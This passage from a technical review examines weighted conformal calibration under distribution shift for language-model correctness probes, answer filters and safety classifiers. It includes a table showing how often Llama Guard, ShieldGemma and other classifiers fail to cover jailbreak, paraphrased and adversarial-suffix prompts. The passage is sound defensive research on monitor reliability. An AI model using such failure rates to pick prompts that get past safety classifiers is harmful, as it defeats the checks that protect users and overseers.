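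If correctness labels arrive during deployment, the operator can instead adjust the rule as it runs. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the working error level after each answer becomes

new level = old level + *γ* × (alpha − miss),

where miss is 1 if the label set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the level and makes the next label set more cautious. If the level starts at 0.1 with *γ* = 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 answers is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%, whatever the sequence of questions.

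This result requires neither covariate shift nor exchangeability, so it still holds when the same probe score comes to indicate a different chance of being correct. But it limits only the long-run average error rate, so a run of errors on a new topic can occur before the level adjusts. The method also needs a label for every answer, including those the system withheld. Users may report some of the wrong answers they see, but they can't check withheld ones, so the operator would have to pay someone to grade those.

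## Experiments with weighted calibration

In several experiments with language models, weighting restored much of the lost coverage but usually made label sets larger or answers shorter. The scores came from sources such as output probabilities, repeated sampling, safety classifiers and other models' ratings. No published experiment appears to apply weighted conformal prediction to a trained truth or correctness probe.

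Larger label sets raise coverage by themselves, so a fair test of the weights also has to measure set size, abstentions or the amount of text removed. Some studies omit these measurements.

### One threshold for each new subject

Lin and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic questions. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs for each of 16 open-weight models. Each question had six options, and the nonconformity score of an option was one minus the model's probability for it. The coverage target was 90%.

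Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP) weights the calibration questions by density ratios estimated from 384-dimensional embeddings. It replaces the new question's weight with a cap, which by default is the largest calibration weight.

In the earlier example, a new question with a weight of 25 had an infinite threshold at alpha = 0.1 because the calibration weights added up to only 200. If the largest calibration weight is 10, the cap reduces the new question's share of the total weight to 10/210, or 4.8%. The threshold is then finite, at the score with 94.5% of the calibration weight at or below it.

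The threshold can still be infinite, but only for the whole batch at once, because all the questions share one cap. Lin and colleagues prove that the capped share lies between 1/(*m* + 1) and 1/(√*m* + 1), where *m* is the effective sample size. At alpha = 0.1, the threshold is therefore always infinite if *m* is below 9 and always finite if *m* is at least 81.

In exchange, DS-CP loses the guarantee that comes with the true density ratios. Its guaranteed coverage is 1 − alpha minus a penalty. As in Barber and colleagues' limit, each calibration question adds its share of the weight times a swap distance to the penalty, so the penalty is unknown without labelled test answers. It is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions and the calibration questions closest to the test question carry most of the weight. The size of the cap comes from the proof, which swaps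 the new score with each calibration score in turn. This works only if the new question's weight is at least as large as every calibration weight.

Without weighting, every model fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs of subjects, and several models had a median below 90%. DS-CP raised the median for every model and made low coverage much less common. Its sets were generally larger, by an amount Lin and colleagues call modest. They plot coverage and set size but don't tabulate them, so the trade-off is hard to quantify exactly.

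The DS-CP paper concludes that the method doesn't simply enlarge every set, because coverage rose most on the pairs where it had been lowest and changed little where it was already above 90%. But a uniformly higher threshold would also raise coverage most where it is lowest. Suppose calibration scores follow N(0, 1) and the threshold rises from the 90% quantile to the 94.5% quantile. Coverage then rises from 90% to 94.5% on test questions with the same score distribution, and from 61% to 72.5% on a subject whose scores follow N(1, 1).

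DS-CP uses one threshold per batch, so on any pair of subjects it gives the same sets as unweighted conformal prediction with some other alpha. The weights can therefore help only if they result in a better alpha for each pair. Showing this would require comparing DS-CP with an unweighted rule that uses one stricter alpha for all pairs and returns sets of the same average size as DS-CP. The main comparison instead uses the unweighted rule at the original alpha.

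Some of the coverage seems to come from the cap itself. In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues multiplied the cap by factors from 0 to 5. Coverage could fall short on pairs with a large shift when the factor was below 1, so reweighting the calibration questions was not always enough. With factors above 1, the sets grew quickly but coverage rose little. Changing the embedding model or the type of classifier made little difference.

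### When the classifier separates the two samples perfectly

Estimated weights can also fail without any obvious sign. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested four models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Leong estimated the density ratios with a logistic classifier on the models' own embeddings and limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10. The calibration set had 300 prompts, and each test used 200 prompts from a different source. The target was 90%.

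The table shows coverage on the new prompts without and with weights. Before the shift, coverage was between 88% and 91.5%.

| Safety classifier | Jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% → 81.0% | 36.5% → 37.0% | 90.0% → 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% → 56.0% | 17.5% → 19.0% | 63.0% → 73.0% |
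| ShieldGemma | 69.0% → 76.5% | 19.0% → 19.5% | 47.0% → 53.0% |

For every model except DeBERTa, the logistic classifier separated the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly. It gave each calibration prompt a near-zero probability of belonging to the new sample, so every weight was set to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting, and they made the effective sample size about 300 out of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign that the two samples were alike.

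The small gains for these three models come at least partly from the fixed weight of 1 that Leong gives the new prompt, which is ten times the weight of each calibration prompt at the floor. The calibration weights add up to 30 and the new prompt brings the total to 31, so the threshold has to cover 0.9 × 31 = 27.9 of the 30 units of calibration weight. This puts it at the 93% quantile of the calibration scores instead of the 90.3% quantile, whatever the new prompts are like.

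The weights stopped collapsing when Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The collapsed weights had already brought ShieldGemma to 76.5%, so PCA accounts for about 13 of the 20.5 percentage points it gained. Leong did not measure coverage after PCA on the other two kinds of prompt.

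The weights depended heavily on the number of dimensions. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. With 32 dimensions, Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20, so its coverage could vary widely from one calibration set to another.

In a control experiment, the weights partly collapsed even without a shift. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into groups of 300 and 200. Using Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings, the logistic classifier still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training prompts, and 30% of the weights fell to the floor. Its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to guessing, so an operator can detect this kind of overfitting by testing the classifier on held-out questions. DeBERTa's embeddings, which also have 768 dimensions, did not cause the problem.

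The recovered coverage is weak evidence that weighting corrects covariate shift. Every calibration prompt was harmless and every new prompt was labelled harmful, so reweighting the calibration prompts cannot show how the model scores harmful ones. The weights can still raise coverage by giving more weight to harmless prompts that the model scores as more likely to be harmful. This raises the threshold, so more prediction sets include both labels.

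Leong did not measure set sizes or abstentions, so the 88.5% and 89.5% may have come with many more abstentions. The code also removes a safeguard in the exact method by using the largest calibration score as the threshold, instead of infinity, when the calibration weights are too small to reach the required share.

### Labelled questions from the new domain

Nie and colleagues used ParaRel to test a version of FactTest for covariate shift. They took the labelled source questions from 15 of ParaRel's 31 domains and the test questions from the other 16.

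For the experiment, 1,000 questions from the new domains were set aside and the model's answers to them were labelled. The density ratios were estimated with a logistic classifier, trained to predict from the words in a question whether a wrong answer came from the calibration set or the new domains. As in Park and colleagues' method, each wrong calibration answer is kept with a probability proportional to its density ratio. The usual FactTest cutoff is then applied to the answers that were kept.

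Nie and colleagues report that the false-acceptance rate stayed within its limit on the new domains and that accepted answers were more accurate than those of the baselines. They show the results in plots, but their discussion doesn't compare the weighted cutoff with an unweighted one, so it is unclear how much the change of domain would have worsened the results without the weights, or how much of that effect the weights corrected.

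The method also had labels that would have made weighting unnecessary. The models got about 60% of questions wrong on the original domains. If the error rate was the same on the new domains, the 1,000 labelled questions included about 600 wrong answers. The high-confidence rule needs only 59 for a 5% limit, so an operator could have calibrated directly on the new domains without assuming covariate shift.

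The theorem behind the method assumes that the density ratios are known and never exceed a fixed bound. In the experiment, the ratios were estimates and the bound was their 90th percentile, so any larger ratio counted as equal to the bound. If a type of question had a ratio of 20 and the bound was 5, the resampled calibration set would contain only a quarter as many of those questions as it should, relative to the rest. Capping the ratios keeps more of the calibration data but can leave the cutoff too low if wrong answers to those questions score highly.

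### Shorter answers with fewer false claims

Conformal filters remove doubtful claims from a response to limit the probability that the filtered response still contains a false claim. Two studies of these filters report both the share of responses left with no false claims and the share of claims kept, so readers can see what is lost by weighting.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores claims by asking three large language models how likely each claim is to be true. Its main method, MACI, combines these ratings and computes a separate threshold for each group of responses. To make the test questions differ from the calibration questions, the researchers ranked answers to medical questions from the MedLFQA dataset by an automatic measure of factuality. They put the easier questions in the calibration pool and the harder ones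 in the test pool.

The weighted version, MACI-DRE, uses a classifier to estimate density ratios from a few numbers, such as prompt length, response length and summaries of the same factuality measure. It then resamples the calibration set in proportion to those ratios. This is close to a best case for weighting, because the classifier's inputs include the variable used to create the shift.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a stream of questions whose mix keeps changing. The method updates its density ratios after each new prompt and recomputes the weighted threshold. Unlike adaptive conformal inference, it doesn't require knowing whether earlier responses were correct. In the simulated tests, each stream had 2,000 steps and mixed questions from two distributions in changing proportions. The datasets were MedLFQA and a set of short biographies called WikiData.

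The table compares results at a 90% target. The first three rows are from the MACI experiment, which divided responses by their risk of containing false claims. The last two are from CoFact, where the mix changed gradually from one distribution to the other.

| Test | No false claims, unweighted | Claims kept, unweighted | No false claims, weighted | Claims kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, low risk | 85% | 57% | 93% | 35% |
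| MedLFQA, medium risk | 82% | 55% | 94% | 27% |
| MedLFQA, high risk | 88% | 39% | 89% | 38% |
| MedLFQA, changing mix | 81% | 91% | 90% | 72% |
| WikiData, changing mix | 88% | 78% | 90% | 75% |

The share of claims kept fell by half in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe it as comparable. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the unweighted filter had been too lenient. The rest came from overcorrection to 94%, well above the 90% target. At an 80% target, weighting raised the medium-risk group from 65% to 84% and the low-risk group from 68% to only 76%, while the high-risk group fell from 77% to 75%. The three groups' average distance from the target shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 at the 80% target, from 5 to 3 at 90%, and from 4 to 1 at 95%.

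CoFact came closer to its target. On MedLFQA, the share of responses with no false claims averaged between 89.4% and 90.0% under each of the four patterns of change that Hu and colleagues tried, compared with 81% to 83% for the unweighted filter. To achieve this, CoFact removed about 20 percentage points more of the claims. On WikiData, the share had fallen by only about 2 points with the unweighted filter, and CoFact recovered them by removing about 3 points more of the claims. The MedLFQA average typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so a single stream could still end somewhat below 90%.

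The same tests included the filter of Cherian and colleagues, which aims to make its error limit hold within groups chosen in advance. On MedLFQA, it left no false claims in about 94% of responses but kept only 36% to 40% of the claims. On WikiData, it kept 91% of the claims, but only about 72% of responses had no false claims. Its protection for the chosen groups evidently did not extend to the shifts in these tests.

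### Shifts that continue during deployment

Hu and colleagues also tested CoFact on real user prompts to a chatbot, ordered by date. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of its target for the first 50 steps, while it had little data on the new prompts, so an operator who relied on it would have had too many false claims just after launch. It came close to the target after about step 150. The unweighted filter stayed below the target throughout.

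CoFact's theorem limits only the average error over the stream. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between that average and alpha is at most

max(*T*^(−2/3) × *V*^(2/3), *T*^(−1/2)) + *n*^(−1/2),

where *T* is the number of steps, *n* is the calibration set size, and *V* adds up how much the input distribution changes from each step to the next. The gap shrinks over time only if *V* grows more slowly than *T*. If the distribution changes by 0.01 at every step, *V* = 0.01 × *T*, and the first term stays at about 0.05 however long the stream runs.

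The theorem also assumes that the relation between input and correctness stays the same, that the density ratios have a particular logistic form, and that the estimated weights don't collapse towards zero on the calibration data. Leong's experiment shows that the last assumption can fail in practice. Real prompts can also violate the first. Hu and colleagues show that topics in the chatbot data changed over time, but they don't show that the relation between input and correctness stayed the same, as it would under a pure covariate shift.

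*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) studies a language model that keeps training on text from new domains, so the model changes along with the questions. The method clusters the test questions to estimate how common each domain is, then reweights or resamples the calibration data to match. A separate rejection step lets the model abstain when its confidence or competence has changed a lot. Zhou and Cheng report that the combination makes conformal prediction more reliable and its output more informative.

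Like weighting by topic, this works only if the mix of questions within each domain stays the same. The weights also can't correct for changes in the model, which require recalibrating on the updated model.

### Auditing error and acceptance rate together

Liu and colleagues tested the joint guarantee behind their certificates, which covers both the error among accepted answers and a minimum acceptance rate. A weighted conformal method had statistically confirmed violations in 40 of 1,024 settings (about 4%), while the formal certificates had none.

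Weighted conformal prediction is designed to guarantee average coverage rather than to meet the joint guarantee, so it can achieve that coverage and still fail the audit. These violations therefore don't contradict its theorem.

The certificates' lack of violations also needs careful interpretation, because a procedure that refused in every setting would have none either. When Liu and colleagues moved from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) to NewsQA (questions about news articles), the test ended in refusal. That protects users from a bad certificate, but it leaves the operator without a cutoff and doesn't show whether a suitable one existed.

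### How far the results carry over to probes

The experiments closest to a correctness probe are in FactTest. Nie and colleagues calibrated two classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They also tested weighting on new domains, but only with scores computed from sampled answers. The classifiers' high acceptance rates on test questions similar to the calibration questions are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on the new domains.

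Leong's safety classifiers resemble probes in another way, since the weights came from internal embeddings. The same collapse could easily affect a probe that reads thousands of activations but has only a few hundred calibration questions. Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions is a reasonable starting point, but the right number depends on the model and the amount of data.

PCA may also discard information that a probe uses. Leong's 32 dimensions retained 82% to 91% of the variance, but a probe may depend on a direction in the remainder. Adding the probe score to the reduced activations would preserve that information and add only one dimension.

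The amounts of coverage recovered are harder to apply to probes. In Lin and colleagues' test, a set that grows from two options to three may still be useful. A probe has only two labels, so when a set grows from one label to two, the system abstains instead of choosing a label. If no sets are empty, an increase of 0.1 in the average set size means the system abstains on another 10% of answers.

ParaRel would suit a direct test of weighted calibration. Researchers could train and calibrate a probe on some of its domains, estimate the weights using only unlabelled questions from the others, and hold back the labels from those other domains to measure the false-acceptance rate. They would also need to report how many right answers the system accepts. Comparing the weighted cutoff with an unweighted one at a fixed, stricter alpha would show whether the weights had adapted to each new domain or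 only made the system more cautious.
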